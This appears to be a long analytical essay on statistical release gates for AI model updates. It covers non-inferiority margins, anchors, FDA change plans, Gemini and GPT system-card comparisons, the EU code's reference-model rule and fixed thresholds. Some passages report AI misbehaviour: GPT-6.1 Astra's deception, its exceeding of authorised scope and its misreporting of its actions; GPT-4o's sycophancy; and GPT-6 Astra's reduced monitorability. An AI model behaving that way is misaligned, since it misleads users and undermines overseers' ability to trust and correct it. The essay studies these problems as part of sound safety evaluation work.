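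A non-inferiority gate does not treat a change with no effect as a mistake. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, built such a gate, called TRUST, which limits the expected share of adopted changes that are worse by more than the margin. They set this limit at 30% over 30 rounds. In the default version, the first test has an error level of 1%, and the level rises by one percentage point with each adopted change, reaching 6% after five adoptions. A language model can raise or lower the level according to how promising a change looks, and the guarantee holds even if the model's assessments are poor.

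They tested TRUST with two models on two reading tests and a programming test. With the usual rule, 45.6% of adopted changes brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. TRUST also ended with higher scores than PACE in all six combinations of model and test, and higher scores than the usual rule in four. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate together adopted only three changes across all runs.

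TRUST would need two modifications for use as a safety gate. The margin was ten percentage points, and the guarantee allows each adopted change to lose almost that much. Scores rarely fell in the experiments because of the changes the agents happened to propose, but the rule does not prevent a steady decline. The error level also rises with every adopted change, even a slightly harmful one. Feng and colleagues avoided this kind of reward because a developer can collect it by switching between two similar versions.

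Two other gates make different compromises. *SAGE* (2026) addresses changes that raise the average score but permanently break something that used to work. It reduced the rate of such regressions in 19 of 20 settings, in one case from 42.8% to zero. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive change a smaller share of one budget and can keep rejecting changes indefinitely when the evidence is unclear. Its statistical components have known guarantees, but there is no proof that the combined system is safe.

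*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if programs can run without limit and proposals can refer to themselves, any gate that always reaches a decision must either accept some change that is not an improvement or miss some change that is. If the test and the number of proposals are finite, a gate can avoid both mistakes, but only as measured by that test. The true score can still fall while the measured score rises in every round.

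Developers can instead restrict the updates themselves. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region around a model's current parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in which every model meets a fixed performance requirement. If an update would take the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back inside. The requirement stays the same after every update, so small losses cannot add up to a breach of it. But each new task adds its own region, and the parameters must stay where all the regions overlap, so later updates have less room. The paper's experiments cover image classification, hate speech detection and adaptation to new languages. The method cannot certify a new model with a different architecture, because the two models have different parameter spaces.

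### The FDA's plans for pre-approved changes

The FDA has since put its 2019 proposal into practice. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer of an AI medical device can include a plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

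The rules also determine which version later devices have to match. The 510(k) process, a common route to the US market, requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, the predicate. A device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next, so chains of comparisons can form much as they do in drug trials.

A predicate that changes under a plan could make such a chain harder to follow. Under the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer must compare a new device with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the predicate's plan. Suppose the FDA clears a device with a sensitivity of 90%. A competitor's device has to match that version, whether later updates under the plan lower sensitivity to 87% or raise it to 95%. This resembles the first-version policy, which prevents a gradual decline but does not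 protect improvements.

A modified device can become the new comparison version, or predicate, only after the manufacturer submits it in a new 510(k) application and the FDA clears it. The rule also gives competitors a stable version to compare their products against. Feng and colleagues mention that manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly to make comparison difficult.

Changes that are each acceptable may have an unacceptable combined effect. According to the device-design company StarFish Medical, the plan must therefore assess the combined effect of all the changes and compare the modified model with the original. AI developers could easily do this by reporting, for every release, how much each harm rate has changed since the first model as well as since the previous one.

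### Which earlier model to compare with

Suppose a developer's first model had a harm rate of 2.0%, its safest had 1.0% and the current one has 1.4%. The margin is half a percentage point. If the tests make no errors, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Comparison | Highest harm rate allowed now | Decline allowed over many releases | Good updates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest release | 1.9% | No limit | Few |
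| First release | 2.5% | Up to the margin below the first release, with the loss of all later gains | Few, if the first release was weak |
| Safest earlier release | 1.5% | Up to the margin below the best overall level reached | Those that give up some safety for a large gain elsewhere |
| All earlier releases, in every category | 1.5%, if there is only one category | Up to the margin below the best level reached in each category | More, because different releases may be safest in different categories |
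| Latest release, with shrinking margins | Depends on the schedule | The sum of all the margins | More and more, unless the tests grow |
| Latest release, with a full review every five releases | 1.9% | Up to five margins between reviews | Few between reviews |

A developer could limit the total decline to half a point over ten releases by shrinking each release's margin to 0.05 points, but testing against such a small margin takes many prompts. Comparing every release with one fixed early model, called an anchor, imposes the same total limit with a half-point margin and a hundredth as many prompts.

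An anchor also limits the damage from mistakes. If the developer accidentally releases an unsafe model, the next candidate still has to meet the old standard.

For each protected category, the best anchor is usually the earlier release that was safest in that category. A candidate within the margin of that release is also within the margin of all the others, including the one in use. The developer should replace the anchor only when a later model proves superior in that category, which is how Feng and colleagues choose benchmarks. It should also retest the anchor on new prompts each time it tests a candidate, so that a lucky early result has no lasting effect, unlike an overestimate of the first drug's effect.

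The main objection to this rule is that the safest model may have been a bad product. If an early release gave few harmful responses because it also refused many harmless requests, every more useful successor might fail the test. The developer can then choose a different anchor as part of a full review, and should publish the reasons and the total change in harm since the old anchor. Quietly going back to using the latest release as the anchor would remove the limit for all future candidates.

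Full reviews are useful even when the anchor works well. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic policy cannot control errors forever without blocking many good updates. They suggested that experts carry out a thorough analysis every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle updates in between. For AI models, such a review could also cover new kinds of harm and replace prompts that no longer distinguish between models. This schedule would probably be too infrequent for a developer that releases several models a year, because safety could decline by a total of five margins over five releases if the developer compares each model only with the one before it.

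### Keeping old models runnable

All the rules that compare a new model with one older than the latest release require the developer to keep old models in working order. Along with each model's parameters, the developer must keep the system prompt, safety filters, tools and settings that users had, and software that can still run them.

Medical-device regulators already expect some of this. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says a manufacturer's update procedures should include plans for returning to an earlier version. The FDA added a section on version control when it finalised its guidance in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024). A developer that can return to an old version in an emergency can usually also run it as an anchor.

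A company that builds products on another developer's model can't test that model on new prompts once the developer retires it. The company can save the model's responses to a large set of private prompts beforehand and have the same judge grade them alongside the candidate's, but this works only until the prompts become outdated. A contract that guarantees access to one fixed version for testing would be a better solution.

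Even an old model that still runs cannot serve as an anchor for abilities it lacks. For example, a text-only model has no rate of harmful responses to images to compare against, and a model without tools has no rate of tool misuse. The first model with a new ability therefore needs a separate safety assessment for that ability before it can become the anchor for later models.

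## How developers and the EU code compare new models with a reference

Google and OpenAI already publish safety comparisons between new models and their predecessors. The EU's code of practice for AI also lets developers skip some duties if a new model is about as safe as an accepted older one. To work as a non-inferiority gate, a comparison like this needs five things:

- a named reference model
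- a margin that the developer set before the test
- a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval
- a stated consequence if the new model does worse
- a link to earlier references, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed

Developers usually name the reference model but rarely publish a margin, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse a new model would have to be for the developer to hold it back.

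### The regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash

For each model in its cost-efficient Gemini Flash line, Google publishes a model card, a short document about the model's abilities, tests and limits. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports automated safety scores only as changes from the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tests check responses against Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

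In the three safety tests, a plus means that the new model broke the policies more often, but for tone and instruction following it means that the new model improved.

| Automated test | April 2025 preview against 2.0 Flash, in points | General release against 2.0 Flash, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
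| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 |

On image prompts, the released model broke the policies about 13 more times per 100 responses than its predecessor. If Google ran the same tests on the preview and the general release, violations also rose between those two versions, by 4.6 percentage points on text and 3.3 on images.

Google says it had trained the model to follow instructions better, so it was more willing to answer prompts that earlier models may have refused by mistake. Staff also read the flagged responses and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". The "not egregious" responses came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

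Even if all of this is true, safety may still have declined, because Google does not report how many responses fell into each group. If half of the 12.9-point rise came from false positives, violations would still have risen by more than six points. False positives can explain the rise only if the grader made more of them on the new model, which is plausible because a model that answers more borderline prompts gives the grader more responses to flag by mistake. Google could have settled the question by publishing a blind human audit of both models' responses.

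Google also had evaluators outside the development team run what it calls assurance evaluations. The evaluators withheld the prompts from the people training the model, which makes it harder to train for the test. They found "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash on the content policies, including child safety. This is the better-designed comparison, but the card gives no numbers for it, and two models would also look similar in a small test if one were moderately worse.

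The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. The card does not state how large a loss would have led the council to refuse release. A non-inferiority gate based on the automated scores would have failed Gemini 2.5 Flash on images with any margin up to 12.9 points, regardless of its 33.5-point gain in instruction following.

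### Gemini 3, 3.5 and 3.6 Flash

The next three models mostly improved on their predecessors, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The table gives each change in percentage points, with a simple total for the three safety tests.

| Automated test | 2.5 against 2.0 | 3 against 2.5 | 3.5 against 3 | 3.6 against 3.5 | Simple total |
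|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +8.7 | −3.1 | −3.9 | −1.35 | +0.35 |
| Violations, several languages | +1.55 | +0.1 | −2.6 | −5.45 | −6.4 |
| Violations, image prompts | +12.9 | −2.3 | 0 | 0 | +10.6 |
| Tone of refusals | +12.7 | +3.8 | +8.9 | −3.31 | |
| Unjustified refusals | | −10.4 | +0.8 | +0.25 | |

In the 3.6 Flash card, Google DeepMind labels each row "lower is better" or "higher is better", whereas the earlier cards mark improvements and regressions with colours. The labels help most with unjustified refusals, because Google describes that test as measuring the model's *ability* to respond to borderline prompts, which would suggest that higher is better. If the later labels also apply to the Gemini 3 Flash results, that model broke the policies less often on text and images and also refused fewer harmless prompts, so Google did not simply make it more cautious.

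Google warns in every one of these cards that it has improved the tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The totals are therefore not reliable evidence that Gemini 3.6 Flash has almost returned to the level of 2.0 Flash on text, or that it is still much worse on images.

Adding up changes measured on different versions of a test can give a misleading total. Suppose a company's first model breaks the policies on 4% of prompts and its second on 12%, a rise of eight points. The company then repairs a grader that had been raising false alarms. On the repaired test, the second model scores 6% and a third scores 3%, a fall of three points. Together, the two changes suggest that the third model is five points worse than the first. But the first model might have scored 2% if the company had rerun it on the repaired test, which would make the third only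 one point worse.

The total is correct if the prompts and the grader stay the same, because the second model's score is added in one comparison and subtracted in the next, so it cancels out. When the test changes, the second model has two different scores, and the difference stays in the total. The first model's old score is also no longer a fair baseline. Google could avoid both problems by running 2.0 Flash on the current tests, which would make it an anchor, but none of the later cards includes that comparison.

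The cards also don't give enough information to tell whether a difference between models is due to chance. Google writes that it expects variation in its automated results, but it gives no confidence intervals, numbers of prompts or underlying violation rates. If both models broke the policies on about 10% of prompts and Google used 1,000 separate prompts for each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 2.6 points either way, so the 2.3-point improvement on images could be due to chance. The image test also showed a change of exactly zero twice in a row, which may mean that the models are equal or that the test is saturated.

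Google combines these relative results with fixed limits. All three later models met "required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed for child safety, but the cards do not include the thresholds' values. For the most severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, and the company checks whether a model could reach them.

Google used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reference instead of repeating the full check for every Flash model. It had tested 3.1 Pro, the more capable model, and found it below every critical level. It then argued that 3.5 Flash was no more dangerous in the relevant areas and was therefore unlikely to reach those levels either. Two months later, it made the same argument for 3.6 Flash, again comparing it with 3.1 Pro. Because the reference stayed the same, small increases in danger from one Flash model to the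 next could not add up unnoticed. Google also ran extra cybersecurity tests on both Flash models because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety reports system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, with GPT-5 Thinking. It compares the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant, from 15 August and 3 October.

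The main test, called Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations modelled on real use. The addendum describes the changes as follows:

| Type of content | Thinking against GPT-5 Thinking | Instant against the August version | Instant against the October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate | Slightly worse | Better | No regression reported |
| Sexual content | Slightly worse | Better | Slightly worse |
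| Violent content | No regression reported | Better | Slightly worse |
| Mental health | Better | Better | Slightly worse |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | Slightly worse | Better | Slightly worse |

GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version on every test but worse than the October version in four categories. A reader who saw only the first comparison would not know that some of the progress made between August and October had been lost. Under the anchor rule from the previous section, the October version would be the reference for those four categories.

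The regressions may also be larger than they look, because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models did not handle well, which favours the new model.

OpenAI found smaller differences on other tests. On a test of known jailbreaks, the Instant model did better than its predecessor, and the Thinking model did about as well as its own. On prompts that combine text and images, both models generally did as well as their predecessors, except that the Thinking model did worse on self-harm.

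OpenAI also measured responses in live traffic during A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. It warned that these results had wide error bars, because bad responses are very rare and the tests were small. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the prepared conversations but better in live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result.

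Both results can be right, because they describe different users. The prepared conversations are typically very long and contain bad responses from older models, so they are close to a worst case. Live traffic is mostly ordinary conversations. The average user may be better off with the new model while someone who already has a strong, unhealthy attachment is worse off. A gate would need a separate margin for each measurement, since the people most at risk are a tiny share of live traffic.

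OpenAI released both models and said it was working on further improvements. The table compares this release with the Gemini Flash cards on the five points.

| | Gemini Flash cards | GPT-5.1 addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Named reference | The previous Flash model | One or two named GPT-5 versions |
| Margin set in advance | None given | None given |
| Uncertainty | A general warning about variation | A verbal level of confidence for most live results |
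| Consequence of a regression | Staff review the flagged responses | Further work after release |
| Link to earlier references | None in the later cards | Two earlier versions, for the Instant model |

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports uncertainty better. It lists the percentage of harmless responses for the new models alongside that of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a margin of error for each, so readers can estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

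Anthropic has also used an earlier model as a reference to decide when a new model needs tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. Several small advances could therefore add up to trigger an assessment, even if none would have done so alone.

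OpenAI's more recent comparisons cover how models behave as agents. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks, because a fall from 20 flags to 10 could be chance, but a fall from 200 to 100 almost certainly is not.

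Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also acknowledged that one safety-related property had worsened, because the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning (Gonzales, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It released the model with automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users' requests involve tools.

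A gate based only on harm rates would miss this kind of loss. A developer that relies on a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour should treat how well that reasoning can be monitored as a protected category with its own margin.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update and restored an earlier version.

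OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update generally did well on the company's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it decided to launch the update based on the other results.

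The comparison did not measure sycophancy, so more prompts or a narrower margin would not have helped. Sycophancy may even have improved the update's A/B test results, since people often enjoy flattery. A developer that measures helpfulness by user approval therefore needs a separate safety test for sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. This is a sensible addition to a statistical gate because expert testers can notice a harm that nobody has written a test for, and letting them stop a release cannot make a false release more likely. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI had also added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

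### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

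These statements suggest a fixed standard, because a "bar" and a "high" level of deception do not depend on an earlier model. But Jain also gave the kind of evidence that a relative gate uses. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

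The public statements do not show which standard OpenAI applied. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 despite slight regressions in several categories, which suggests that being worse than the predecessor was not enough on its own to block a release. By September 2026, OpenAI may have been applying a stricter rule, or the new regressions may have been larger or more dangerous. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions can cause damage that its user does not discover in time. OpenAI most likely judged the overall level of risk and used the comparison with GPT-6 Astra as part of the evidence.

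Whichever standard it used, OpenAI put safety before capability, as a non-inferiority gate does, and did not let the expected capability gains outweigh the failed safety tests. Users could continue with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI published neither a margin nor test results, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the decision was or whether the next model will face the same standard.

### The EU's "safe reference model"

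The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models because of what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among its signatories. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

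The code's main test uses fixed limits. Each developer defines measurable levels of risk and releases a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Appendix 2 adds a shortcut based on comparison with an earlier model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a "safe reference model":

1. The model was on the market before the code's publication. Otherwise, it must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the developer's report on it.
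2. The developer knows enough about the model, including its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
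2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. There are no known differences between the models, for example in behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Both sets of conditions apply separately to each systemic risk, so a model can qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks. Similarly, a candidate model can pass a non-inferiority test in one protected category and fail in another.

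The second condition requires lower scores because the benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a less capable model is usually less dangerous. The web edition in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies benchmarks for general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. A developer may disregard minor increases in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

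The EU rule is unsuitable as a gate for most major upgrades, because a model far more capable than its reference would normally fail the benchmark condition. The rule suits smaller, cheaper versions of a model and modest updates. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably fail on two counts if GPT-6 Astra were the reference, because it was expected to be more capable and its developer knew of worse behaviour.

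### How much difference the EU rule allows

The code does not give a number for the "negligible" margin of error or a confidence level for the comparison. But it does require developers to use a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or missing information about the reference model. A wider safety margin makes the test harder to pass, unlike a wider non-inferiority margin.

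If a new model is exactly as capable as its reference, its chance of passing depends heavily on the calculation. If the developer only checks whether the new model's measured score is equal to or lower than the reference's, the model passes about half the time. If the developer requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the new score minus the reference score to be at or below zero, it passes about 2.5% of the time. Both rates are too low, because the rule is meant to accept such models. A small numerical margin, agreed in advance with the AI Office, would let them pass if the test is large enough.

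The other two conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows, so, as with the no-detected-harm rule, a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer reasons to fail its model. The code limits this problem by requiring the developer to identify the model's risks first and to explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

### Which duties the comparison removes

A developer whose model qualifies does not have to:

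- have independent outside experts evaluate the model for the risk in question
- give outside evaluators free access to the model after release so that they can keep studying that risk
- update its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every identified risk
- publish a summary of that report

A developer whose models all qualify does not have to publish a summary of its general safety framework either. It must still report serious incidents, and it must update its report if it has good reason to doubt that the risks are acceptable.

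These exemptions avoid duplicated work when a new model really is similar to an old one. They also remove the outside evaluators and the public summary, which are the best ways to discover that the developer's comparison was wrong. Publishing the reference model's name and the benchmark results would be a small burden on the developer and would let others check the claim of similarity.

The code contains another relative rule, for protecting models from theft. A developer does not have to follow the security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Each better downloadable model raises this reference and exempts more models, so a developer could lower its security without changing its own model. That makes sense if a thief would gain nothing that is not already freely available, but an overall comparison can miss a model that is weaker in general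 but stronger in one dangerous area.

### Whether a qualifying model can become the next reference

If it can, the EU rule allows the same kind of chain as in drug trials. Each new model could be slightly more capable than the last, with every step small enough to disregard.

The code does not directly address whether a model that qualified for exemptions can later serve as a reference. A reference model released after the code's publication must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Samwald and colleagues elsewhere describe what a qualifying model may skip as exempted or reduced "parts of" that full process. This wording better fits the reading that a model that used the exemptions cannot serve as a reference until its developer completes the missing parts. Every new model would then be compared with a fully assessed one, so small increases in risk could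 not build up from one model to the next. A developer might instead argue that a qualifying model has completed the full process because it has done everything the code required of it.

The AI Office could remove the doubt by confirming the stricter reading. A weakness would remain at the start of the chain, because models released before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment if they meet the other two conditions.

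A reference can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for the models that relied on it, or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for those models. They can stay on the market in the meantime unless the developer finds that their own risks are unacceptable. Six months is a long time for a widely used model to stay on the market, particularly if the evidence against the reference also applies to similar models.

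## Relative gates against fixed safety limits

OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra involved two kinds of release rule, a company standard and a comparison to the previous model. A relative gate, such as a non-inferiority test, limits how much worse a candidate may be than a reference model, while an absolute threshold limits how harmful the candidate may be, regardless of how harmful earlier models were.

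### The case for a relative gate

The difference between two models is easier to measure than the true harm rate of either. In the earlier example of a faulty grader, both measured harm rates were about four points too high, but the measured difference between them was off by only 0.35 points. A developer using a 4% ceiling would have blocked both models, even though their true rates were 2% and 3%.

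*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about catastrophes, which are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Nobody can confidently say how likely a given model is to contribute to a biological attack, but evaluators can still compare two models.

A relative gate also avoids having to settle what harm rate is tolerable, a dispute that could delay any rule for years. People who disagree about whether a 2% rate is tolerable may still agree that the next model should not be noticeably worse than the current one. The gate also preserves the safety users already have. If the current model's harm rate is 0.2%, a fixed ceiling of 2% would allow the next model's rate to be ten times as high, while a margin of 0.05 percentage points would limit it to 0.25%.

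### The case against

A relative gate can pass an unsafe model if the reference model is also unsafe. If the current model responds harmfully to 10% of the test prompts, a candidate at 10.4% is within a margin of half a percentage point, and the test can't show that 10% was already too high. This is why the EU code accepts only certain models as references.

A very safe reference can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model refuses almost every medical question and has a harm rate of 0.1%. Its successor answers most of them well and has a harm rate of 0.7%. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the successor fails even if patients are better off with it, though it would pass a fixed limit of 1%.

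An equal or lower harm rate can also mean more harm, because more people use the new model or because its failures are graver:

| | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harm rate | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations a day | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| Share of those that lead to serious injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Serious injuries a day | 10 | 135 |

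The candidate would pass any non-inferiority test on the harm rate if the test used enough prompts. Even with no growth in use, it would cause 45 serious injuries a day instead of 10. A more capable model could plausibly have this problem, because when it does help with a dangerous request, its instructions are more likely to work.

Whether the growth in use counts against the candidate depends on its cause. If use would have tripled anyway, the old model would have produced 30,000 harmful conversations a day, and replacing it prevents 3,000 of them. If use tripled because the candidate is better, its release causes most of the increase in harm, apart from harm that the same people would have encountered in other products.

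A fixed limit on the harm rate has the same weakness, because both models would also pass a 1% limit. If use triples, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.33% to keep harmful conversations at 10,000 a day. To address more serious failures, it could make "complete and usable instructions" a protected category with its own limit.

### What an absolute threshold needs

Industries with long safety records express absolute limits as the probability of a particular kind of accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

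Limits like these stop drift because they stay fixed even when each product is slightly worse than the last. They also let people debate risks to human life instead of benchmark scores. But a harm rate on a set of test prompts is not the probability of an accident. If a developer switches to easier prompts, a 2% ceiling becomes more lenient without anyone changing it. A relative gate is less sensitive to such a switch because it tests both models on the new prompts.

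Most AI developers instead use safety frameworks based mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the current frameworks to commitments that 16 companies signed at the Seoul AI summit. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the research organisation METR includes a cyberattack tier, which a model reaches when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

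An evaluator can measure a model's capability, but the result does not show how many attacks would follow. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk and often leave out outside factors, such as who might want to attack. This makes it hard to show that a given safeguard is strong enough. Many thresholds are also vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that every current threshold for biological weapons depends on a word such as "significant" or "material", so developers still have to use their judgement.

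*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework promises to avoid "severe harm" without defining it. The paper recommends stating the largest acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, for example in deaths or economic damage. This would be closer to the aviation limit, although a developer would have far less accident data to support its figure.

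Even a well-founded fixed limit lets safety decline until the model reaches it. The ALARP principle in safety engineering partly remedies this by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, a developer whose model has a harm rate of 0.2% could not let that rate rise merely because the limit is 2%. A non-inferiority test against the existing model is one way to check for such a rise.

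### Numerical limits at xAI and Anthropic

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published unusually specific limits and later removed them. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) left the choice of thresholds to a future version. For a test of practical virology, it wrote "X% (e.g. 15%)" beside the average expert's score of 22.1%.

By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

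A limit of 1 in 20 is less strict than it sounds. If each new wording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 wordings would have a 51% chance of getting an answer, and someone who tried 59 would have a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so a model might keep refusing for longer than this calculation predicts, or a good jailbreak might work every time.

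The framework also gave no sample size or confidence level for this limit. If a model answered 4 of 100 restricted questions, it would appear to pass, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 10%. To show with 97.5% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, xAI would need at least 72 questions, even if the model refused all of them.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised an earlier version of the framework, which had the same two limits, for not specifying whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A longer copy of the essay also criticised xAI for playing down a coding model's MASK results on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for intended use.

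xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, has neither number. Instead, xAI must find each risk acceptable after allowing for a "margin of security", and the final decision reflects an overall judgement of the evidence. The new version covers more kinds of harm and considers their scale and probability, which a MASK score cannot do. But outsiders could have checked a model against the old limits, however loose they were, and they have no way to check a model against "acceptable". The change also weakens the claim that absolute thresholds prevent drift. They do so only while the developer leaves them alone.

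Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains a numerical threshold for the speed of AI development, which could outpace safety work if AI systems did most of the research. One way to reach the threshold is for progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research, so it does not rise as automation spreads.

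Even so, Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and it writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not.

On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, which tentatively concluded that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner considers the two statements compatible because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of research. Applying the numerical threshold therefore still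 required a forecast. Meeting it triggers more scrutiny and stronger safeguards but, unlike exceeding a harm ceiling, does not automatically block a release.

### Comparing with competitors and public tools

Another reference, used by several developers, is what other companies' models, or tools such as internet search, already make possible. These developers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond that. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. The table describes five of them at that time.

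| Developer | What it compares with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Only a material advantage over these counts as dangerous |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including downloadable models | The comparison informs its judgement of a model's risk level |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | A model is "critical" only if the threat could not occur without it |
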